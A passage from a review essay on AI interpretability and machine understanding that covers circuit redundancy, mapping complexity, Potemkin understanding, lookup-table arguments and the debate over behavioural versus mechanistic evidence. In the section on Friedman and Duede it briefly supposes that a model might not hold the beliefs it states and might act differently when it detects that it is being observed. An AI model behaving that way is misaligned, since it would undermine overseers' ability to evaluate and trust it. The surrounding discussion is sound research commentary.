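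They also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for places in the network that matched the algorithms' steps. To test a match, they ran the network on one input, replaced some of its internal values with those from another input, and checked whether the output changed as it would if the network followed the algorithm. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

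The number of explanations grew quickly with the size of the network. The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the hidden layers went from two units to five. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity.

Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that large language models are very different from these networks, but later studies have found similar results in language models. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, used sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which GPT-2 should complete with "Juana". They searched for a small set of connections that could do this with all the others switched off, then searched again with a penalty for choosing the same connections. The two sets had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, each about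 4% of the network. Both scored 100%, but they shared only 96 connections.

This does not prove that GPT-2 normally uses both. The search selects connections for their success at the task, so the selection may create some of the ability it appears to find. Chen and colleagues nevertheless conclude that each set is one valid mechanism among many, and that researchers should stop presenting any one set as *the* mechanism for a task.

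Yavuz found the same kind of redundancy within groups of neurons. Each question had two steps, such as naming the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. Yavuz copied the values of a group of 12 neurons from the simpler question of which country it stands in into the full question. This often made the model favour "France" over "Paris". Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. Across three models, the whole group changed the preferred answer for 28 questions, and for 17 of them, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it on their own.

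*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) argues, based on models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, that circuits with different structures can be interchangeable in function, so different circuits do not always mean different methods. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) presents evidence that a model may also use different mechanisms for different examples of the same task. A single benchmark score could then be an average over several ways of answering.

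Méloux and colleagues also consider whether this matters. Classical mechanics has two formulations, Lagrange's and Hamilton's, that describe the world differently but make the same predictions, so a physicist can use either to calculate an orbit. Similarly, someone who only wants to predict or control a model can use any explanation that works.

That is a good reply as long as the explanations agree on every input that matters. They must agree for XOR, which has only four possible inputs, but for language, two explanations can fit every item in a test and still make different predictions about the next passage. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) identifies this as a common cause of findings that fail to generalise. Someone with several explanations of a network therefore has to find inputs on which the explanations disagree, just as the tester needed longer sums to expose the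 lookup table.

### When the mapping does the work

To match an algorithm with a network, researchers need a mapping that specifies what in the network corresponds to each step of the algorithm. A mapping can be as simple as "this neuron is the carry", or it can be a complicated program. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if there is no limit on how complicated the mapping can be, almost any network matches any algorithm for its task. The proof assumes, among other things, that the network solves the task, that each layer keeps all the information about the input, and that for every possible output, each layer has some internal state that produces it.

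The lookup table shows how this can happen. Suppose it stores all 810,000 sums of two three-digit numbers, and a researcher wants to test whether it carries. The researcher uses the mapping to hold the carries at 0 while the table adds 347 and 285. In the adder, this would change the answer from 632 to 522. The table has no carries, but a complex enough mapping can calculate 522 itself and replace the digits inside the table with those of another sum that gives 522, such as 247 + 275. The table then returns 522 and passes the test, even though all the carrying took place in the mapping.

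Sutter and colleagues found that this also happens in practice. They tested an algorithm that checks the order of the names in the task with Juana and Kristi. With a complicated mapping, the algorithm matched language models perfectly even when the models had random weights and could not do the task.

The theorem does not guarantee that anyone can learn such a mapping from limited data, or that it will work on new inputs. In these experiments, though, the researchers scored the mappings on examples not used in training.

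Simpler mappings were more informative. With a linear mapping, which can combine activations only by weighted sums, the match improved as the model learned the task and came close to perfect only in the fully trained model. This restriction assumes that models store information linearly, but researchers have found some exceptions. They could therefore miss a real mechanism with a strict limit on the mapping, or find one that isn't there with a loose limit. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to set the limit.

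A researcher can at least repeat the analysis on a copy of the network with random weights. If the mapping finds the algorithm there too, finding it in the trained model is not evidence that the model learned it.

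## What evidence would show that a system understands?

Two researchers can agree on a model's scores, and even on how it works, yet disagree about whether it understands anything. According to *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), such disputes often come more from different assumptions about what understanding requires than from disagreement about the facts.

*Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) tries to bring those assumptions into the open. It treats understanding as a relation between a system and a target, so every question about it has the form "Does S understand T?" The system could be language models in general, one trained model, a model with internet access, or a model together with the person who writes its prompts. The target could be the meanings of English words, English grammar or the physics of falling objects. The question "Does AI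 understand language?" doesn't fully specify the system or the target.

### Abilities and internal models

Chen and colleagues imagine two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP stores a list of measured distances. EQUATION calculates the distance as *d* = ½*gt*², where *t* is the time in seconds and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared. For three seconds, EQUATION gives 0.5 × 9.8 × 9 = 44.1 metres. On one test, LOOK-UP gets 83% of the answers right and EQUATION gets 76%, because the stored measurements include the effect of air resistance, which the formula ignores.

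On an ability-based account, understanding consists of what a system can do. Researchers who use such accounts usually care about a wider range of performance than the score on this test, which alone would imply that LOOK-UP understands falling objects better than EQUATION. For example, if LOOK-UP has entries only for whole seconds, it has no answer for 2.5 seconds, while EQUATION gives 30.6 metres. Evidence of understanding would therefore include success on unfamiliar cases, on misleading inputs and on questions about what would happen if something were different. But it is hard to decide how far to generalise, because good predictions for heavy balls in a vacuum might show an understanding of falling objects, or only of heavy balls in a vacuum.

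On a model-based account, a system understands if it has the right internal representations or algorithms. EQUATION explicitly represents how distance depends on time and LOOK-UP doesn't, so EQUATION has the better claim to understanding, even with the lower score. The evidence has to come from examining the system's internals, and a test score is only an indirect sign of them. We also have to decide which internal properties count. These properties must at least affect what the system does, since we would hesitate to say that a person who keeps misapplying Newton's law of gravitation understands it, even if a brain scan showed that the law was encoded somewhere.

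Chen and colleagues discuss two further requirements that people sometimes add to either account. The first concerns a system's history. An image classifier may have learned "class 949" from photographs of strawberries, and this connection may be part of what makes the class about strawberries. The second concerns experience. A mother who tells her 13-year-old daughter "you don't know what love is" probably means that her daughter hasn't experienced it. Training records can help establish a system's history, but there is no accepted way to measure experience.

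The best account of understanding depends on what people want the system for. For a tool, performance may be enough. Someone who studies a chess program to learn new strategies needs to know how it works inside, and someone choosing an AI therapist may also care about its history and experience.

### A machine that looks up every reply

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by finding everything said so far in an enormous lookup table and giving the reply stored beside it. With enough sensible replies in the table, the machine could pass the test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950 just by retrieving text. In that test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which.

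Konigsberg (2026) concludes in *Beyond Behavior* that, for any behavioural criterion of intelligence, some possible system meets it through a mechanism nobody would call intelligent. If so, understanding requires more than passing a test. Passing can still be good evidence of understanding, because the strength of that evidence depends on which systems could realistically pass.

Block's machine, which looks up its replies in a table, could not realistically exist. Suppose the judge can choose among 1,000 sensible messages at every turn. The machine then needs replies for 1,000¹⁰ = 10³⁰ different ten-turn conversations. At 27 turns the number is 10⁸¹, more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. A language model with a few billion weights has no room for such a table, so it must produce most of its replies by some more compact method. It might use a good model of the subject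 or a large collection of shortcuts, and Block's example doesn't help us tell which.

A lookup table needs far fewer entries to pass a benchmark than to hold a long conversation. A table with 1,000 entries can pass a fixed test of 1,000 items, and a model that saw those items in training may have stored something similar. The lookup-table example is therefore a better warning about published tests than about long conversations with an unpredictable judge.

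Someone who holds an ability-based account could also point out that the table is finite, so a judge who talks for long enough will get no reply. But one can imagine a bigger table for any fixed length of conversation. The remaining disagreement is about whether a complete table would understand, which no experiment could settle.

### When a human exam misleads

Human exams have only a few questions, but teachers still treat them as evidence of understanding. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) explain in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that this works because people misunderstand a concept in a small number of predictable ways, so a few well-chosen questions can rule out all of those misunderstandings. It may not work for models, because they may misunderstand concepts in ways that people don't.

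In the formal version, *X* is the set of all pieces of text relevant to a concept. For haiku, these include possible definitions and possible poems. An interpretation is a function *f* that labels each piece of text as valid (1) or invalid (0). Only one interpretation, *f*\*, is correct. *F*<sub>h</sub> is the set of interpretations that people could have, and *F*<sub>l</sub> is the set that language models could have.

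A keystone is a set of examples, *S*, with none to spare, that satisfies this condition:

if *f* is in *F*<sub>h</sub> and *f*(*x*) = *f*\*(*x*) for every *x* in *S*, then *f* = *f*\*

A person who gets the keystone right must understand the concept. A model has Potemkin understanding if it gets the keystone right but misunderstands the concept. The name refers to Potemkin villages, which were façades with nothing behind them.

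Suppose everyone either knows that a haiku has lines of five, seven and five syllables or thinks the middle line has eight.

| Test-taker | Gives the right definition | Accepts a 5-7-5 poem | Rejects a 5-8-5 poem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person who understands | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Person who thinks the pattern is 5-8-5 | No | No | No |
| Model with Potemkin understanding | Yes | Yes | No |

For these people, a correct definition alone is a keystone, meaning it is enough to show that they understand the concept. An examiner who concluded from the same evidence that the model understands it would be wrong.

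Mancoridis and colleagues show that keystones are valid tests for models if models misunderstand concepts in the same ways people do (*F*<sub>l</sub> = *F*<sub>h</sub>). They also write that human benchmarks are valid *only* under this condition, which is stronger than their definitions require. A model that defined a haiku as any poem about a frog would be making a mistake no person makes, but the test would still detect it because the model would get the definition question wrong. The test is invalid only if a model can misunderstand a concept and still answer every keystone question correctly.

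### Defining a concept and using it

To find out whether models have such misunderstandings, Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven of them on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. Each model first defined a concept. It then had to judge whether examples fitted the concept, write an example that met certain conditions, and edit an example so that it did or didn't fit.

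The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. The table shows how they did on the other tasks when their definition was correct.

| Task | Potemkin rate | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Judging examples | 0.55 | 27.5% |
| Writing an example | 0.40 | 40% |
| Editing an example | 0.40 | 40% |

The two columns differ for judging because the researchers doubled the error rate there. Guessing would get half of those answers right, so after doubling, 1 means no better than guessing. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, but then completed a poem by pairing "out" with "soft". When asked, it correctly said that those words don't rhyme.

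A model might make such errors because it has a consistent but mistaken idea of the concept, or because it has conflicting ideas. To tell these apart, Mancoridis and colleagues asked models to write an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked them in a separate query whether what they had written was an example. The models' two answers conflicted about 11% of the time on average, from 1.5% for o3-mini to 32% for GPT-4o. The researchers take this as a sign of conflicting ideas, but that explanation doesn't fit every model. DeepSeek-R1's answers conflicted only 2% of the time, yet it still got 39% of the writing tasks and 52% of the editing tasks wrong.

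Mancoridis and colleagues also automated the search for failures. When a model answered a question from the benchmark MMLU correctly, they had it write and answer five related questions, then grade its answers. They also had it write and grade slightly wrong answers, to catch a model that marked everything correct. The grades were wrong about 31% of the time. They call this a lower bound on misunderstanding, because a model can also mark its own mistakes correct. But a wrong grade can come from a slip rather than a misunderstanding. In their example, Claude correctly worked out that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, then failed to agree with its own answer. It may have miscounted the generations.

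One objection is that a definition isn't a keystone for people either, because a student can memorize one without understanding it, just as Kintsch and Rawson's reader could repeat a text about heart valves without understanding how the heart works. Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated this and repeated the analysis with a stricter keystone, which also required the model to judge several examples correctly. The models' later performance was only modestly better. However, they counted a concept as understood only if the model then got ten more questions right, and a model that is right 90% of the time would do that for only 35% of concepts.

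We also don't know how well people would have done on these tasks. To show that the tasks are not too hard, the researchers give examples of mistakes that they think no one who understood the concept would make. This is convincing for "out" and "soft", but less so for a question about whether a Reddit post shows a particular psychological bias, because reasonable people might disagree with the expert labels.

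These error rates describe models from 2024 and early 2025, not current ones. The formal argument doesn't depend on the rates. Anyone who gives a model a human exam still assumes that the model can't pass it while misunderstanding the material in a way no person would.

### Understanding that fails to reach the answer

In *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) think "Potemkin", which implies an empty façade, is the wrong word for GPT-4o's trouble with rhymes, because the model could explain the rhyme scheme and spot the error. In people, the abilities to explain a task, do it and find mistakes in it usually go together. A language model has many mechanisms working in parallel, so it can have some of these abilities without the others.

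They describe four ways in which a model can fail even though it contains a sound mechanism for the task:

- **Dormancy:** the mechanism doesn't become active.
- **Misrecruitment:** it becomes active, but other parts of the model apply it to the case incorrectly.
- **Interference:** less reliable mechanisms outweigh it.
- **Too little computation:** the model has to answer before it can make proper use of what it has.

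Their best example is a small network that Vafa, one of Mancoridis's co-authors, had earlier trained with colleagues to predict each turn of a taxi in Manhattan. The predicted turns were nearly always legal, but some implied streets that could not exist, and the network did much worse when the researchers forced frequent detours. Vafa and colleagues concluded that it was far from recovering the true street map. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas later found an accurate map in the network's activations. The fault was in the part that marks the taxi's position on the map, which gave too weak a signal on unfamiliar journeys.

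Queloz and Beckmann separate the depth of a model's understanding from its hold, which is how reliably the understanding controls what the model does. The taxi network had a good map but a weak hold, so the taxi could still go the wrong way. The difference matters to an engineer, because a missing map and a weak position signal need different repairs. Either fault is a good reason for a passenger not to rely on the network.

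People could also use this account to excuse any failure, since they can always suppose that a sound mechanism is hidden somewhere. To prevent this, someone has to find the mechanism and show what it does. Queloz and Beckmann describe a study of models that were failing to balance parentheses, in which strengthening the reliable mechanisms raised accuracy from about zero to nearly 100%. They accept that GPT-4o's rhyming behaviour alone doesn't show whether a sound mechanism was present.

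Good performance can mislead in the same way. A version of GPT-2 classified film reviews as positive or negative well, but it relied partly on the names of actors who had appeared mostly in positive or mostly in negative reviews. Swapping the name often reversed the classification. Queloz and Beckmann therefore propose that a model understands what it is doing in a given case when the case correctly activates sound mechanisms and those mechanisms control the output. The mechanisms can differ from case to case, which fits the evidence that a model can have several ways of doing one task.

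### Three tiers of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz's earlier paper, *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), sorts the findings about models' internals into three tiers.

**Conceptual understanding** means connecting different appearances of the same thing. Researchers at Anthropic found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. Its strongest responses were all to that bridge. When they set its activation to ten times its usual maximum, the model described itself as the bridge, which shows that the feature affected what the model wrote.

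**State-of-the-world understanding** means representing the current state of things and, in some cases, keeping track of changes. Othello-GPT is a small model that learned the board game Othello only from lists of moves. Its designers kept a quarter of the possible games out of its training, and it still predicted legal moves in those games. A probe trained on the model's activations recovered the contents of the board with an error rate as low as 1.7%. When researchers changed the colour of a disc in the model's internal representation of the board, the model predicted moves that were legal on the altered board.

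**Principled understanding** means having a rule that unifies many facts. The standard example is a small network that learned to add numbers that start again after a fixed point, as hours do on a clock. At first it seemed only to memorise its training examples, but after much more training it abruptly began to get new sums right. Researchers found that it represented numbers as angles and added the angles. On a 12-hour clock, each hour is 30°, so eight hours after six o'clock is 180° + 240° = 420°. Subtracting a full turn of 360° leaves 60°, which is two o'clock.

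Queloz and Beckmann add a surprising result from a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B. When asked for the month eight months after June, the model computed 8 + 6 using the same 28 neurons that it used for ordinary sums, and later layers converted 14 into February. It could have used a circle with 12 positions instead.

Beckmann and Queloz caution that Othello has only 64 squares and no hidden information, so success there doesn't show that a model can keep track of the wider world. Othello-GPT also seemed to rely less on its internal board near the end of a game, when simpler rules may be enough. Beckmann and Queloz expect models to mix all three kinds of understanding with memorised text and rough shortcuts, so finding one good mechanism doesn't show how a model gets its other answers.

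### Labels for what is inside

*Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) argues that nobody can label something inside a model a belief, desire or intention without studying behaviour in many different situations.

Probe results can depend heavily on the labels researchers choose. Simple probes of Othello-GPT failed when researchers labelled discs black or white, but worked when they labelled them "mine" or "yours". A probe for "true" could similarly be detecting "widely believed" or "reasonable", because the same sentences would often fit all three labels.

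Friedman and Duede's main example is the difference between believing something and accepting it. A defence lawyer may accept for a trial that a client is innocent without believing it. Either state can guide what the lawyer says in court, so telling them apart would require seeing what the lawyer does elsewhere, since acceptance depends on the practical situation and belief is supposed to follow the evidence. A probe trained on a list of true and false sentences is unlikely to distinguish belief from acceptance.

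They find a precedent in research on weakly electric fish, which sense their surroundings with an electric field. Scientists had studied the fish's responses by applying signals across the whole body. They realised only after watching the fish hunt that these signals resembled messages from other fish, while prey produced signals over a small area. When they applied signals to a small area instead, they found a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

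Friedman and Duede therefore want severe tests, which a system would almost certainly fail if the hypothesis about it were false. They suggest varying the prompts, the available tools and the earlier conversation. One study they cite found that models' stated beliefs and choices of action changed after the models read about or debated a topic.

That study also shows the weakness of relying on behaviour. Friedman and Duede acknowledge that a model may not hold the beliefs it states. They add that it might act differently when it detects that someone is observing it, so even a wide range of tests could mislead. Internal evidence might reveal these differences. Researchers could also record a model's internals while they vary the situation, which would answer much of the objection to probes.

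Friedman and Duede accept that research on internals is worth doing but doubt that it matters most. Their argument is strong when the question is what to call an internal state, but weaker when people have already drawn the wrong conclusion from a system's behaviour, as they did with the taxi network.

### Is behaviour enough?

Konigsberg starts from the opposite worry, that AI researchers rely too much on behaviour. He traces this to Turing, who set aside the question of whether machines think and asked whether they could converse like people. Different mechanisms can produce the same output, some by reasoning and others by recalling a memorised answer. Konigsberg thinks no test limited to inputs and outputs can show which mechanism was responsible.

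He compares the field to psychology before the late 1950s, when behaviourists studied only what they could observe and excluded mental processes from their explanations. This changed when psychologists began to infer those processes from several kinds of evidence. In a 1971 experiment, Shepard and Metzler asked people whether two drawings showed the same object from different angles. Each additional 60° of rotation added about one second to the response time, as if people were turning the object in their minds at a steady speed, and accuracy scores alone would not have shown this pattern.

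Konigsberg wants AI evaluation to change in four ways:

- Researchers should separate claims about performance from claims about reasoning or understanding.
- They should collect evidence about the process, including evidence from a model's internals.
- They should develop theories that predict how each possible mechanism would behave.
- They should study how abilities develop during training, as well as testing the finished model.

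Response times are also behaviour, which is a problem for the argument. So are the results of another study Konigsberg cites, in which adding an irrelevant sentence to school mathematics problems lowered some models' scores by more than 20 points. He describes such experiments as going beyond the behavioural framework, but the researchers only changed the inputs and recorded the outputs. Their results count only against relying on a single score from a fixed list of questions. Cherep and colleagues draw the more moderate conclusion that evaluators should observe and perturb AI agents systematically, and they regard work on the agents' internals as complementary.

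Konigsberg is still right that some uncertainty will remain, because testers can't try every input. Looking inside the network reduces that uncertainty but doesn't remove it, because several explanations can fit what researchers find there.

### The charge of a double standard

The position paper *Stop Demanding Mechanistic Understanding of AI That We Have Never Achieved* goes further than Cherep and colleagues. It argues that requiring a mechanistic account of AI is a double standard, because we rely on people and medicines without one. Employers give people jobs with heavy responsibilities because of how they perform, without scanning their brains. Doctors prescribe lithium and give anaesthetics without a complete account of how these drugs work.

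The paper proposes a benchmark on which methods of explaining a model would compete to predict what it does. A pilot with Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, compared a probe of the model's activations with features of its behaviour on unfamiliar kinds of data. The measure was the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast probability and what happened, so 0 is perfect. The behavioural features scored 0.104 and the probe scored 0.501, which the paper describes as chance level. This is a useful warning about probes, but it concerns one small model and one simple method, and it doesn't show how a method that intervenes on the model, such as the one that traced Claude's addition, would have done.

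Konigsberg, originally arguing against Turing, has a good reply to the comparison with people. We don't judge other people on behaviour alone. When someone reports being in pain, we also know that they have a nervous system and a body like ours, and that they learned what pain is by feeling it. The same applies to exams. Chen and colleagues note that GPT-4 scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam, but that its score doesn't reflect legal experience and may not reflect the ability to generalise that the exam tests in people.

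Mancoridis and colleagues' condition makes this reply more precise. An exam can be a fair test of people because examiners know roughly how people go wrong. Asking for more evidence from a model that passes the same exam is a double standard only if the exam would also catch the ways the model goes wrong. The position paper offers some evidence that models and people fail in similar ways. It reports that, in four families of models, limiting the length of written reasoning harms reasoning in several steps but leaves pattern matching intact, as mental overload does in people. It also cites a correlation of 0.79 between brains and language models in next-word prediction. But a model could resemble people in both respects and still be unable to follow a rhyme scheme it can define.

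An article from Warwick Business School suggests that users cross-examine AI systems, which is a more demanding way to treat them like people. People often invent reasons for what they do, so others question them, look for contradictions and ask what would change their minds. Doing the same with an AI system would expose some inconsistencies, like those between GPT-4o's poem and its judgement of the rhyme, but it wouldn't show that a consistent explanation was faithful.

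The examples of lithium and anaesthesia support a narrower conclusion, that performance can justify using a system without settling whether it understands. Doctors trust these treatments because trials have tested them on patients like those who will receive them. Similarly, a hospital could reasonably trust an AI system for a particular job after enough tests on that job, without knowing how the system works. But passing those tests wouldn't establish that the system understands the job, just as a successful trial doesn't establish that lithium understands depression. The case for examining how the system works gets stronger as its tasks become less like those it has been tested on.

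### What each explanation can establish

People who say that a model understands something may mean several things, which need different evidence. The table below shows what one could conclude about a system that has passed a test, given a good task explanation, a good model interpretation, or both.

The claim that a model uses the same method as people is especially easy to confuse with the others. Claude, for example, could add 36 and 59 without using the school method it described. To show that a model adds as people do, we would also need evidence about how people add.

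| Claim about the system | Task explanation and score | Model interpretation | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| It passes these items | Established by the score | Can predict the result if someone supplies the items | Also explain why it passes |
| It has the ability | Good evidence if the items require the ability and the system hasn't memorised them | Shows what the system computes, but not whether that counts as the ability | Stronger evidence, because each can expose errors in the other |
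| It will keep the ability on new tasks | Supports predictions for tasks with similar demands | Can show where the mechanism should work, if the system uses it there | Support more specific predictions, which still need testing |
| It uses the human method | Can't establish this, though errors may count for or against it | Can show the system's method, but not the human one | Can establish this only with separate evidence about people |
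| It understands | Can be enough on an ability-based account, if the tests are broad | Needed on a model-based account, along with a theory of the target | Can support the claim on either account, but can't show that the system has experiences |
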